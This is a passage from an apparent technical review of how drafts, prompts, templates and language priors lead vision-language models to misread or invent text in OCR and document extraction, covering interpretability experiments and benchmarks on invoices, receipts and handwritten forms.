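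Even a model's own draft may be useful when the model would otherwise leave text out. In one Lakota collection, the CER on text that mixed Lakota and English was 3.98% with drafts and 8.82% without. Wright and colleagues suggest that the models without drafts may have omitted text, for example by transcribing only the English. A draft that contains both languages could help prevent this. The result is tentative because the collection has only five such pages.

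### Correcting pages that the model cannot see

In *Judge a Book by Its Cover*, Gutteridge, Jackson and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme use of drafts. They gave a model an OCR draft of every page of a handwritten document but an image of only one page, and asked it to correct the whole text.

The method relies on recurring errors. By comparing a page's image with its draft, a model can learn how the OCR software misreads this person's handwriting. In one example, the software had confused the letter "i" with the digit "1" on the first page, and the model then restored the word "in" on a second page it had never seen.

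The table shows the CER for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Handwriting | OCR draft | Images, no draft | Draft, no images | Draft and all images | Draft and first page's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English passages copied by volunteers | 3.81% | 1.16% | 1.57% | 0.64% | 0.65% |
| Records of a British charity | 14.41% | 6.42% | 7.47% | 6.46% | 5.83% |
| Jeremy Bentham's notes | 11.18% | 9.74% | 9.54% | 8.67% | 8.56% |
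| Chinese | 12.84% | 13.55% | 33.17% | 8.39% | 12.61% |

For the English documents, giving Gemini one page image worked about as well as giving it all of them. Gemini corrected the unseen pages using only the draft, the context and what it had learned from the visible page, and these corrections reduced errors considerably.

In the Chinese results, Gemini's corrections raised the CER from 12.84% to 33.17% when it saw no images. Adding the first page brought the CER back to about the draft's level. The CER fell to 8.94% when another model chose which page to show, so the choice of page may matter a great deal. GPT-4o did not improve on the Chinese draft with any method, even when it had both the draft and every image.

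Correcting pages without seeing them seems especially risky for names and numbers, which are hard to guess from context, and an average error rate could hide such mistakes. Gutteridge and colleagues therefore had a language model count serious errors, including wrong names and invented text, in the copied English passages. Gemini made 1.00 per document with the draft and the first page's image, and 1.32 with the draft and every image, so the missing images did not lead to more serious errors on these documents.

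Most of the documents had only two to four pages, and the results combine the page the model saw with the pages it didn't. In a further test with ten documents averaging 11.5 pages, the method using only the first page's image was still the best or tied for best. Gutteridge and colleagues ran each method once, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Telling a model not to correct the text

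Lee and colleagues tried to prevent rewriting by forbidding it in the prompt. They tested two models on the misspelled English pages of FaithC4. In the longer prompt, they warned the model that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told it to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. The table shows the word error rates. The rate for altered pages is the rate on clean pages plus the reported increase.

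| Model and prompt | Clean pages | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, usual prompt | 0.29% | 2.33% | 2.34% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no-correction prompt | 0.66% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, usual prompt | 0.25% | 1.73% | 1.88% | 0.99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no-correction prompt | 0.34% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 0.84% |

Lee and colleagues report that the new prompt cut the error added by the misspellings by roughly 30% to 50%. This figure is correct but makes the prompt look more effective than it was, because the error rate on clean pages also rose. The total error on altered pages fell by only 10% to 26%.

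On an average clean page, Qwen3-VL got about two more words wrong with the new prompt, and Qwen3.5 about half a word more. The prompt could therefore do more harm than good for someone whose documents contain far fewer misspellings than FaithC4's altered pages.

The new prompt combines an instruction with a claim about the page. The claim raises the model's prior probability for strange strings, which helps on altered pages and misleads on clean ones. This claim alone could explain both the benefit and the harm. A prompt that only asked for an exact copy would show whether the instruction has any effect of its own. Lee and colleagues report only total errors for this test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less rewriting.

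They then turned on the models' reasoning mode while keeping the no-correction prompt. The errors added by misspellings barely changed. For scrambled words, the increase went from 1.07 to 1.21 percentage points for Qwen3-VL and from 1.04 to 1.07 for Qwen3.5. But neither model wrote any reasoning, so the test cannot show whether reasoning helps.

Qwen3-VL's error rate on clean pages fell back from 0.66% to 0.29% in this test. Because the model had not done any reasoning, some other difference between the runs must have caused the change. The extra errors on clean pages may therefore not be a stable effect of the no-correction prompt.

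Kim and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence on reasoning, but only for photographs. They asked models to think step by step before answering the larger questions that contained a false detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 38% to 49% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 40% to 55%, while GPT-5's stayed at 14%.

Other parts of a request can also conflict with its instructions. Usman found that a required field could override them in forms that had no truthful option. A user who wants an exact copy needs an output format that allows one.

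### When a hint informs and when it misleads

Under the probability rule, a hint's value depends on how closely it is tied to the page. If the clerk has just read €1,480.00 off the paper invoice, the number is strong evidence, because people seldom misread a clear total. If the clerk took it from the original order, it shows what the total on the invoice should be.

Suppose that 99% of the wholesaler's invoices match the order. The print is faint, and the marks favour €1,430.00 over €1,480.00 by 20 to 1. The hint favours €1,480.00 by at least 99 to 1, so an ideal reader would still choose €1,480.00, giving it a probability of at least 83%. As with the "Net 80" invoice, the hint would improve average accuracy but hide exceptions, such as the overcharges and undercharges that the clerk may be looking for. The clerk would do better to ask for the total without mentioning the order, then compare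 the two numbers.

A draft's usefulness depends mainly on whether its errors differ from the model's own. UTRNet's text helped Gemini even though it contained more mistakes than Gemini's own reading, while a model's own transcription added little. A draft from a different kind of system is therefore more promising than a second attempt by the same model, even if the other system is less accurate.

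Real models also have to detect wrong hints, and whether they do seems to depend on how wrong the hint looks. Tesseract's worst Urdu drafts had no measurable effect, while a fluent description that supported one wrong answer lowered models' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average. If another model has already changed "flage gasket" to "flange gasket" in a draft, the mistake looks more natural than the correct text. The Urdu and German studies report only overall error rates for their drafts, so they do not show how often models copied such plausible mistakes.

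## Measurements and interventions inside the models

Changing the page or the prompt can show that an expectation altered a model's output, but not how it did so. With open models, researchers can also record the model's intermediate values and change some of them. Several groups have used these methods to find out whether reading errors arise in the vision encoder or in the language model that writes the text.

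### Observing a model and intervening in it

Each layer of the language model holds one vector for every position in the sequence, which may be a piece of the image, a word of the prompt or text the model has already written. Attention heads update these vectors using weights, which set how much a head takes from each position, and values, which are the content it takes. A small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the result is called the feed-forward output.

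Suppose one attention head puts a large weight on €1,480.00 in the clerk's message whenever a model wrongly writes that total. The head may be copying the number, or another component may already have made €1,480.00 the most likely output and the head's weight may be a side effect. The weight would correlate with the error in the same way in both cases.

An intervention can separate the two explanations. In an ablation, researchers disable a component, run the model again and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy an internal value from the first run into the second, and see whether the second output moves towards the first. Nothing else is altered, so the altered component must have caused any change in the output. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) uses ablation to study reading. It removes the part of a model's internal vectors that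 carries printed text, then tests whether the model reads worse but keeps its other abilities.

Interventions can mislead too. Disabling almost any component may do some damage, so good researchers also disable randomly chosen ones for comparison. Other components may also compensate for the disabled one, in which case the damage understates its role.

### The altered word in Qwen3-VL-4B

Lee and colleagues recorded internal values of Qwen3-VL-4B while it answered questions about a highlighted word. They compared the values for each altered word with those for the original at ten of the model's 36 layers, including the last.

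One measurement was the attention weight on the image of the highlighted word when the model began its answer. The table shows this weight for altered words, relative to the original words.

| Layer | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.14 times | 1.69 times | 1.28 times |
| 12 | 0.79 times | 0.47 times | 0.45 times |
| 32 | 1.93 times | 1.68 times | 1.13 times |

The other measurement used cosine similarity to compare the feed-forward outputs for the original and altered words at the last position before the answer. A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Up to layer 12, the similarities were above 0.999. By the last layer, they had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alike letters and 0.32 for random strings.

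Lee and colleagues then divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by their similarity in the last layer.

| Group of about 102 words | Average similarity | Words rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the original | 0.34 | 0 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0 |
| Third | 0.55 | 1 |
| Most similar to the original | 0.73 | 19 |

The reported rewriting rate of 4.66% for the last group is 19 out of all 408 words. Within the group, the rate is about 19%. The model therefore rewrote words almost only when its final state was close to its state for the ordinary word, but even then it did not rewrite most of them.

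Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but fails to act on it. The higher attention in some layers is evidence against the model generally failing to attend to altered words. It is weaker evidence about the words the model rewrote, because the averages cover all the scrambled words and only 5% of those were rewritten. In the group with 19 rewritten words, attention to the highlighted word was about a quarter lower than in the two groups with none. The model may therefore have attended less to the few words it rewrote.

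The similarity result is also hard to interpret. The last layer comes just before the output, so its state largely reflects what the model is about to write. If the model is about to write "standard" for both "standard" and "sdanartd", the two states should be similar whatever caused the error. The similarity could therefore be a result of the rewriting, not its cause. Similarity is also hard to separate from word length, because short words had more similar states and were the ones the model rewrote.

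Researchers could use patching to copy an earlier layer's state from the original word into the run with the altered word, and see whether rewriting became more common. Lee and colleagues observed one model without intervening in it, and they had 20 rewritten words to study.

### Disabling the heads that pass on a false number

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* provides causal evidence, though for counting rather than reading. The researchers found that models often accepted the number of objects stated in a prompt when it was too high, and then looked for the attention heads responsible. They disabled one head at a time by replacing its output at every position with the head's average output over all positions. This removes the head's token-specific information but roughly preserves the size of its output.

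The researchers ranked the heads by how often disabling each one switched the model's answer from the prompt's number to the true count. Disabling a single head in the first layer did so in 39% of cases for Qwen2-VL, 49% for LLaVA-OneVision and 31% for Janus-Pro. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads from the same layers.

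| Answers to false prompts | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's number, intact model | 43% | 57% | 64% |
| Prompt's number, random heads disabled | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Prompt's number, top heads disabled | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| True count, intact model | 46% | 38% | 31% |
| True count, top heads disabled | 78% | 71% | 71% |

The models could still count with the top heads disabled. On questions that asked only how many objects there were, accuracy changed by about one percentage point in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision. Disabling random heads had only a small effect, so general damage does not explain the result.

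These heads seem to belong to the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different vision encoders but are both built on the language model Qwen2. They share their two highest-ranked heads and five of their top ten.

The same heads also affected answers about colour. When a prompt named the wrong colour for an object, such as a purple banana, LLaVA-OneVision accepted it 99% of the time before the intervention and 5% afterwards. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. This was a demanding test because the researchers had chosen the heads using only the counting task.

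Disabling more of these heads does not always make a model more faithful to the image. Disabling Qwen2-VL's top three heads corrected 67% of its errors, but disabling its top ten corrected only 3%, probably because doing so interfered with the model's ability to answer.

A head can evidently have a large effect on the output even when its attention weights do not explain that effect. LLaVA-OneVision's top head attends mostly to nearby text and Janus-Pro's attends mostly to the image, and neither focuses clearly on the number in the prompt.

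### Attention drift in photographs of text

Shu and colleagues give attention a more central role in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*. They studied cases where Mini-Monkey and Qwen2.5-VL misread signs and other text in photographs. For each mistake, they calculated how strongly each layer favoured the first wrong token over the correct one. They also measured how much of the attention between image positions went to the area containing the text.

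Layers with more attention on the text tended to favour the wrong token less. The correlations were between −0.68 and −0.80 on three benchmarks (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Shu and colleagues call the loss of focus "attention drift" and argue that it contributes significantly to these errors.

But the correlations compare layers within the same mistake, not misread words with correctly read ones, so they cannot show that the model paid less attention to the words it got wrong. Attention and the preference for a token could also both change from layer to layer for unrelated reasons.

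Shu and colleagues intervened by mixing the state of the layer with the most attention on the text into that of the final layer, with a weight of 10%. On their test of unusual text, Mini-Monkey's score rose from 46.5 to 50.6, Qwen2.5-VL's from 48.3 to 53.8, and LLaVA-NeXT's only from 27.9 to 28.5.

The gains suggest that some earlier layers contain information about the printed text that the final layer does not fully use. The gains do not show that attention drift caused the errors, because mixing the states does not redirect the models' attention. Mixing in randomly chosen intermediate layers also reduced errors on the unusual text but made the models worse at reading ordinary text.

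*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave objects it invented almost as much attention as objects that were in the image. Text may be different, since it occupies a definite place on the page even when a model misreads it. Still, the amount of attention alone is a weak guide to whether a model used what was there.

### Heads that both read and copy

Huangfu and colleagues found that many of the heads Qwen2-VL-2B uses for OCR also copy text from a prompt. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identifies copying heads with a test in which a head scores when the input token it gives the most weight is also the token the model writes next.

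The overlap between the two groups is only a correlation, so Huangfu and colleagues also disabled each group of heads and tested the model on the other group's task. Disabling the top 20 copying heads raised Qwen2-VL-2B's error in transcribing page images from 11% to 62%. Disabling the top 20 heads for reading text reduced its recall from 91% to 36% when it copied a passage from a text prompt. Disabling the heads common to both groups barely affected its answers to questions about which objects were in a photograph, so these heads are not needed for all visual tasks.

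The connection was weaker in the newer Qwen3-VL-2B. Its rankings overlapped about as much, but disabling the top 20 OCR heads did not affect copying. Disabling the top 27 heads for reading running text lowered recall from 100% to 97%, while disabling the top 27 for reading tables lowered it to 41%. Copying in this model must therefore rely partly on other heads.

#### What the shared heads carry

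Huangfu and colleagues used activation patching to find what information the shared heads pass on. In one example, two images were identical except that one showed "Score = 3" and the other "Score = 8". Qwen2-VL-2B read both correctly. The researchers ran the model on the first image and kept the heads' attention weights, but replaced the values that came from the digit with those from the second image.

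The difference between the model's scores for "3" and "8" corresponds to odds of about 144,000 to 1 in favour of "3" before patching and about 850 to 1 afterwards, so patching divided the odds by about 170. Patching random heads divided them by only about 1.5, and patching the shared heads at an unrelated spot in the image had no effect.

The model still wrote "3". Across 184 such pairs of text images, patching always moved the odds towards the other character but never changed the model's most likely token. The shared heads therefore carry evidence about which character is on the page, but other components must carry some of it too.

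When Huangfu and colleagues disabled the top 20 OCR heads in MinerU2.5, a model specialised for documents, it wrote "twelve" for "eleven" in one example and changed a table cell from "Forbidden" to "Allowed" in another. These are only examples, but they show that a model with an intact vision encoder can produce a plausible wrong word when its language model receives less of the encoder's information. Disabling one of these heads changed only spacing or notation, even though that head had much of its visual attention on the correct part of the image.

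Training a model specifically for OCR does not seem to replace this mechanism. In Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, 17 to 20 of the top 20 OCR heads were the same before and after the training, although their relative importance changed.

### Do the prompt and the page compete?

If the same heads copy from the prompt and read from the page, the two processes might interfere with each other. A total of €1,480.00 in the clerk's message could draw attention away from the printed €1,430.00, or the heads could pass on both numbers and the model would output the one with the stronger signal. This is inferred from the overlap, and Huangfu and colleagues did not test it.

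The heads that pass on false numbers in the counting task may not be the ones that read and copy text, since the two groups appear at quite different stages. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the top ten heads that pass on false numbers are all in layers 0 to 15, and half of them are in layer 0. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the heads for reading text and tables are centred near layer 19 of 28. The comparison is inexact because the models differ in size.

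The models could still repeat a sentence from the prompt in 96% to 100% of cases after the heads that pass on false numbers were disabled. Disabling the copying heads that Huangfu and colleagues identified would probably impair copying more, since even the overlapping OCR heads were important for copying in Qwen2-VL-2B.

Alternatively, the two groups may work in sequence. The early heads could spread the prompt's number to other positions, and later heads could then copy it into the output. A wrong total in the prompt would then affect the reading without any direct competition between prompt and page. This is also an inference. Researchers could test it by putting a wrong total in the prompt and patching the early and late heads separately.

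Some evidence suggests that reading competes with other visual tasks. *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026) reports that removing a model's internal information about printed text improved its counting by up to 6.9 percentage points. This indicates that printed text can interfere with counting, but it does not show that text in a prompt interferes with reading.

### Errors linked to the vision encoder

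Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, trace document errors to an earlier stage. They studied cases where a model reports information as if it had seen it, although the relevant marks are damaged or missing. Their test set, DocHallu, has 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images. Every model they tested made these errors, more often with numbers than with words.

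In activation patching experiments, the errors were strongly associated with mistakes introduced in the vision encoder. These mistakes could then pass into the language model and grow as it wrote its answer.

The two images in a pair differ only in the damage, so any difference between the model's readings has to enter through the encoder. If researchers patch the encoder's output from the original image into the run with the damaged one, they restore the missing information. If the model then answers better, this would show that the information had been missing, but it would not explain why the model wrote a number instead of reporting that the number was unreadable.

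The higher error rate for numbers fits this distinction, because context rarely reveals a missing digit. Whether a model flags the missing digit depends on its encoder, its training and instructions, and how its language model responds to weak evidence.

Hwang and colleagues also had a language model check the answers and filter out content it suspected was invented. This reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36% on average and by up to 88%. The filter works only on finished answers, so its success does not indicate which component caused an error.

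### Conflicting accounts or different errors?

The studies mostly describe different errors. In the counting experiments, the image contained enough information for the right answer, and disabling heads in the language model restored it. In DocHallu, the damage had removed information, so no change to the language model could recover digits that the context does not determine. A model can have both weaknesses, so evidence of one in the encoder is not evidence against another in the language model.

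Each study's method also limited what it could find. The researchers who studied counting disabled attention heads only in the language model, so they could not have identified a faulty part of the encoder. Hwang and colleagues changed only the image, so they could not have detected an error caused by a false prompt.

The accounts come closer to conflicting over legible but unusual words. Lee and colleagues attribute rewriting to the language prior and assume that the model has detected the alteration. But an encoder can also favour familiar words. Liu and colleagues tested their image-reconstruction training on CHAOS-Bench, the benchmark with single-letter changes, and the model with this training kept 2.6 percentage points more of the altered words than the model without it. They think the training made the encoder less likely to learn "semantic shortcuts", which would mean representing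 a familiar word at the expense of the exact letters.

If so, an expectation about language can affect the reading before the language model receives anything. The effect in this experiment was small, however.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by printing "Net 80" and "Net 30" on otherwise identical invoices and selecting the cases in which a model writes "Net 30" for both. If the encoder's outputs for the 8 and the 3 are nearly the same, the difference was lost in the encoder. If they clearly differ, the difference reached the language model but didn't affect its answer, and patching could then show at which layer it was lost. The image pairs that Huangfu and colleagues made are almost suitable, but they include only correct readings, and this test requires errors.

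## Benchmarks on real invoices, receipts and forms

The experiments so far mostly used pages, forms or prompts that researchers had changed to provoke errors. Benchmarks measure how often models make errors on everyday paperwork from businesses and clinics. They also reveal problems that tests of how expectations affect reading would miss, such as a model stopping halfway through a long list.

Benchmarks are weaker evidence about causes because they record the same wrong answer whatever produced it. A model might return a total of €1,480.00 for the plumbing wholesaler's invoice because the scan blurred the "3", or because the model took the number from the wrong row, added up the items incorrectly, or expected that total.

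### Present, null and omitted values

Researchers score field extraction by comparing a model's output with an answer key. For each field, the key has either a value or null, which means the page has no value for that field. The model can return a value, return null or leave the field out.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both called *ExtractBench*, treat missing fields differently. The one from the company Contextual AI (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a value, null and a missing field. It counts an omission when the answer key has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the answer key has null and the output has a value. The one from LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), scores a missing field as if the model had returned null.

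Suppose that two systems each extract four fields from the wholesaler's invoice.

| Field | Answer key | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice date | 3 April 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| Total | €1,430.00 | €1,430.00 | €1,430.00 |
| Payment term | 80 days | 80 days | Left out |
| Purchase order number | Null | The customer number | Null |

Scores usually combine precision, the share of returned answers that are right, and recall, the share of expected answers that the system found. Under LlamaIndex's rules, every single-valued field counts towards both measures, even if the right answer is null. Each system got three of four fields right, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 75%.

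Under Contextual AI's rules, system A has one hallucination and system B has one omission. Each would count as one failed field in the benchmark's overall pass rate, so only the error types distinguish an invented value from a missed one.

A scoring rule that ignored nulls would also give the two systems different scores. System A would have 75% precision and 100% recall, because it returned four values, including all three in the answer key. System B would have 100% precision and 67% recall, but it would get no credit for correctly leaving the purchase order number empty.

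System A's output looks complete, and its false number could lead the accounts department to match the invoice to the wrong order. System B leaves a gap that software can detect. If B had returned null for the payment term, that would appear to mean the invoice has no payment term, but LlamaIndex's score would be the same.

### Low scores without misreading

LlamaIndex's benchmark has 370 documents of 67 types, including some synthetic lists. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on it in June and July 2026. LlamaIndex's own top product came first with an F1 of 95.6%. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex scored 93.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code 87.1%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.8%.

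Some of the lower scores have causes unrelated to reading or expectation. On documents of more than 50 pages, Gemini's precision was 83.7% but its recall was only 26.5%. Under these rules, precision and recall can differ only because of repeated records, such as table rows, so the gap shows that Gemini left out most of the rows.

A system also scores zero for any document for which it returns no output. Gemini returned nothing for 43 of the 370 documents, nearly always because of a limit on the size of the schema, input or output. Claude Code failed on 34. Gemini's score of 0% on forms with more than 150 fields therefore reflects missing output rather than misread text. Similarly, none of the six models that Ferguson and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields.

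Individual wrong values are harder to explain. On a degraded scan of a list of creditors' lawyers and other parties, the model Lift 9B changed "Philadelphia Pike" to "Philadelphia Pkwy", "Marsal" to "Marsai" and "Good" to "Godic". The poor scan could explain all three errors. The first also looks like rewriting, since "Pkwy" is a common abbreviation in American addresses, but no knowledge of English would favour "Marsai" or "Godic".

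The benchmark has one useful control, a set of 38 documents that each appear in a clean and a degraded version, with the same schema and correct values. Comparing the versions can show how much image quality affects a system, but it can't show priming.

### Empty fields on handwritten forms

Forms with many blank spaces are a good test of whether models invent values. *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, published in April 2026, used South African maternity records, which clinic staff fill in by hand. Most models recognised at least 85% of empty fields, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 93%, but this test used only four made-up forms. The results for nine models on 49 real forms are more informative.

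| Model | Empty fields left empty | Filled fields correct (median form) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 83% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 51% |

The three Claude models could process only 46 of the forms, because the other images were too large.

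A high rate on empty fields is not enough to show that a model reads forms well. On the made-up forms, Qwen2-VL-2B recognised 87% of the empty fields but got none of the filled ones right.

The form has 194 fields, and GPT-5.4's accuracy figures imply that about half are empty on a typical form. Even the best error rate on empty fields, GPT-5.4's 6%, would then mean about six invented entries per form, although the prompt included an instruction not to infer missing information.

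Some of these entries may be misreadings rather than inventions. The researchers listed the fields that seven of the models filled most often when they should have been empty. Three were checkbox fields. When these should have been blank, the models filled in the method for estimating the delivery date 100% of the time, and family history of diabetes and of tuberculosis 98% of the time each. The researchers think the models took the layout of the delivery date boxes as a sign that staff had ticked one.

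Another possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to enter "0" for these particular checkboxes when they were empty, while the answer key may have had null. If so, a model that followed the instruction would be counted as having invented a value. This mismatch would explain rates this close to 100% at least as well as nearly every model misreading nearly every form would.

HIV status at the first visit, at 96%, has a different problem because the template offered only "Un-known", "Positive" and "Negative", with no obvious option for a blank field. This resembles the PhantomFill forms that had no truthful option, although "Un-known" is far less harmful than an invented diagnosis.

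The models also often wrote a decimal point where staff had used a comma. The researchers interpret this as the models using a familiar format instead of copying the text exactly. The output format could also explain it, because JSON allows only a decimal point in numbers.

### What a better template improved

The study of maternity records also compared two versions of the template that the models had to fill in. One had only field names, while the other listed the permitted answers for fields with a fixed set of options, such as "NVD" and "C/S" for types of delivery.

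The list made a large difference to rare answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's macro F1, an average that gives rare and common answers equal weight, rose from 0.39 to 0.66. Its F1 with more weight on common answers rose only from 0.86 to 0.91, and its accuracy over the whole form rose from 84% to 85%.

These gains may partly reflect more consistent wording in the answers. Without the list, a model that reads the type of delivery correctly can write "normal vaginal delivery" instead of "NVD" and be marked wrong. The researchers noticed that the models gave many more distinct answers without the list, which supports this explanation. For a clinic's database, consistent wording is an improvement even if the models read the handwriting no better.

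The list of options did little to prevent invented values. For eight of the nine models, the share of empty fields with an invented value changed by at most two percentage points. For GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 7% to 17%, probably because the model often copied the whole list into the field. So a better template can improve a model's answers for fields that staff filled in without making it more reliable on fields they left blank.

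### Fields that are partly unreadable

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that combines legible, damaged and unreadable characters in one field. Its 400 test items use receipts, identity cards and other documents. The researchers blurred or covered parts of the answers and sorted the characters into three groups:

- clear characters, which the model should copy
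- damaged characters that a person could still recognise, which it should also copy
- unrecognisable characters, which it should replace with a space

In their example, the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly covered and the "ti" is completely hidden. The correct answer is "Beau" and "ful" with a gap between them, so a model that writes "Beautiful" fails the task even though it has guessed the original word correctly. This rule is stricter than many readers would want for an ordinary word, but it suits an identity number.

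He and colleagues calculate the similarity of two strings as 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer string. By this measure, "Beautiful" is 78% similar to the correct answer, so this wrong guess still earns most of the credit. A moderate average score therefore does not show whether a model left gaps or filled them with guesses.

The scores were low for all the models except the one that the researchers had trained themselves.

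| Model | Clear characters | Damaged or hidden characters | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 35% | 34% |
| InternVL3-78B | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 55% | 61% | 57% |

GPT-4o did worse on the clear characters than on the damaged ones, so poor reading can't be the main reason for its low score. It also answered 163 of 200 ordinary field-extraction questions correctly on OCRBench, a standard test. The models probably had trouble sorting characters by legibility in the benchmark's required format, which the trained model had practised. The trained model's lead of 28 percentage points over GPT-4o therefore reflects both better judgement about unreadable text and familiarity with the task.

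A comparison between versions of the trained model avoids most of this problem. The version rewarded only for clear characters scored 44% on damaged and hidden ones, compared with 61% for the version also rewarded for those characters and for the final answer. The trained model read ordinary documents about as well as it had before training. All the general-purpose models in this test date from early 2025 or earlier.

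### Sorting errors by type

Researchers sometimes examine wrong values to try to find the cause. *UNIKIE-BENCH* tested 15 models and describes four types of error, with an example of each.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual perception | A tax amount of 4.32 instead of the printed 2.32 |
| Layout | A nearby line of text instead of the address |
| Meaning of the field | The net total instead of the gross total |
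| Hallucination | An address that appears nowhere on the page |

The types describe how the output differs from the page, and each difference could have more than one cause. The invented address looks like a clear effect of expectation, but that expectation could come from the document type, the field name or a general tendency to complete forms. The benchmark's prompt may also have contributed, because it included instructions to fill in the schema but no instructions for absent values.

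Pelgrom and Grahn (2025), in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, counted such errors by GPT-4o and ARIA, an open model, on 3,000 Swedish receipts. They checked each model's reading of five fields per receipt against an answer key and assigned every error to one of three categories.

| Category | GPT-4o | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Did not identify the requested information | 138 | 4,124 |
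| Identified it but wrote it incorrectly | 403 | 605 |
| "Skewed training data" | 103 | 129 |
| All errors | 644 | 4,858 |

Most of ARIA's errors were omissions. In 98% of its errors on company registration numbers, it left the field empty. GPT-4o more often gave an answer that was close but incorrect.

The third category covers words or numbers that the annotators thought came from the training data and could not be misreadings. It accounts for 16% of GPT-4o's errors and 3% of ARIA's. Pelgrom and Grahn did not examine the training data or test the models on altered receipts, so the cause given in the category's name is unconfirmed.

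Their own measurements make the cause less certain. For 85 of GPT-4o's 103 errors in this category, the answer was at least 60% similar to the correct one. All the answers in the category for incorrect writing were also at least that similar. A misreading would usually produce a similar string, but training could have the same effect if it led a model to change an unusual number into a more familiar one that looks like it. Similarity is even less informative for dates, which account for most of ARIA's errors in this category, because two unrelated dates in the same format share many characters.

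The study also doesn't measure how often the models invent values for absent fields, because Pelgrom and Grahn removed every comparison in which the answer key was empty.

### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent errors are correct readings. Pelgrom and Grahn checked GPT-4o's 1,133 apparent errors by hand and removed 489 because the receipt supported both the model's answer and the one in the answer key. For example, a company's name might appear both with and without "AB", or a receipt might show a total of 180 kronor and a card payment of 179.90. The check removed almost four-fifths of the apparent errors in company names.

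Someone also has to check the page before an "extra" value can count as evidence of a template-driven insertion. If a model returns a delivery date that is missing from the answer key, a program will count it as invented, but the date may be on the page and the annotator may have missed it. UNIKIE-BENCH reports that a review of the public datasets considered for the benchmark found incomplete values, as well as values in the keys that were not in the documents.

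Models can also influence the answer key. For most of the real documents in LlamaIndex's benchmark, Zhang and colleagues started with the values that several extraction systems agreed on, and reviewers then examined the disputed values. The researchers chose systems from different model families because related systems share mistakes.

Different model families can also share expectations, as Arbel and Hoffman found when six models all missed the same five contract clauses. If every system reads "Net 80" as "Net 30", the wrong term enters the answer key, and a system that later reads the page correctly loses a point. This method is therefore least reliable for the errors that a study of expectations most needs to find. The benchmark's 169 scanned forms are better evidence because a person checked every field.

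### Checking values against the page

A business has no answer key for a new invoice, so the simplest way to test an extracted value is to search for it in the page's text. UNIKIE-BENCH measures "faithfulness" this way, counting a value as faithful if it appears in the page's OCR text.

Models with higher pass rates on this test generally extracted fields more accurately. But some models with similar pass rates had very different accuracy, because a value can be on the page and still be the wrong answer. The test used generated documents with verified text. On a real scan, an OCR error can make the test reject a correct value, or accept a wrong one if the model made the same mistake. The test also has to allow for normalised dates.

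Arithmetic gives a second test. If the wholesaler's three rows cost €620, €480 and €330, they add up to the printed total of €1,430, and a total of €1,480 would fail. Dates can be tested similarly. If the invoice also has a due date of 22 June 2026, that date is 80 days after 3 April, so a payment term of 30 days must be wrong. Checking only that the due date comes after the invoice date would miss the error.

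The table shows what these tests would do with five wrong outputs.

| Wrong output | Page search | Sum or date test |
|---|---|---|
| €1,480.00, a total that appears only in the user's message | Catches it | Catches it |
| The customer number as the purchase order number | Misses it | Does not apply |
| "30" for the payment term, on an invoice that also lists 30 bolts | Misses it | Catches it only if the due date is printed |
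| A total that the model calculated for an invoice without one | Catches it, unless the number appears elsewhere | Misses it |
| "No" for a checkbox that the form does not have | Has no text to look for | Does not apply |

LlamaIndex's benchmark includes a real case like the second row. A health insurer's payment notice gave a status for each claim but left the status of the individual service lines blank. The extraction service Datalab copied "APPROVES" and "DENIES" from the claims into the blank fields. Both words were on the page, so searching for them would not have caught the error. On the same notice, GPT-5.4 Nano returned the heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as a patient's name, which a search would also have missed.

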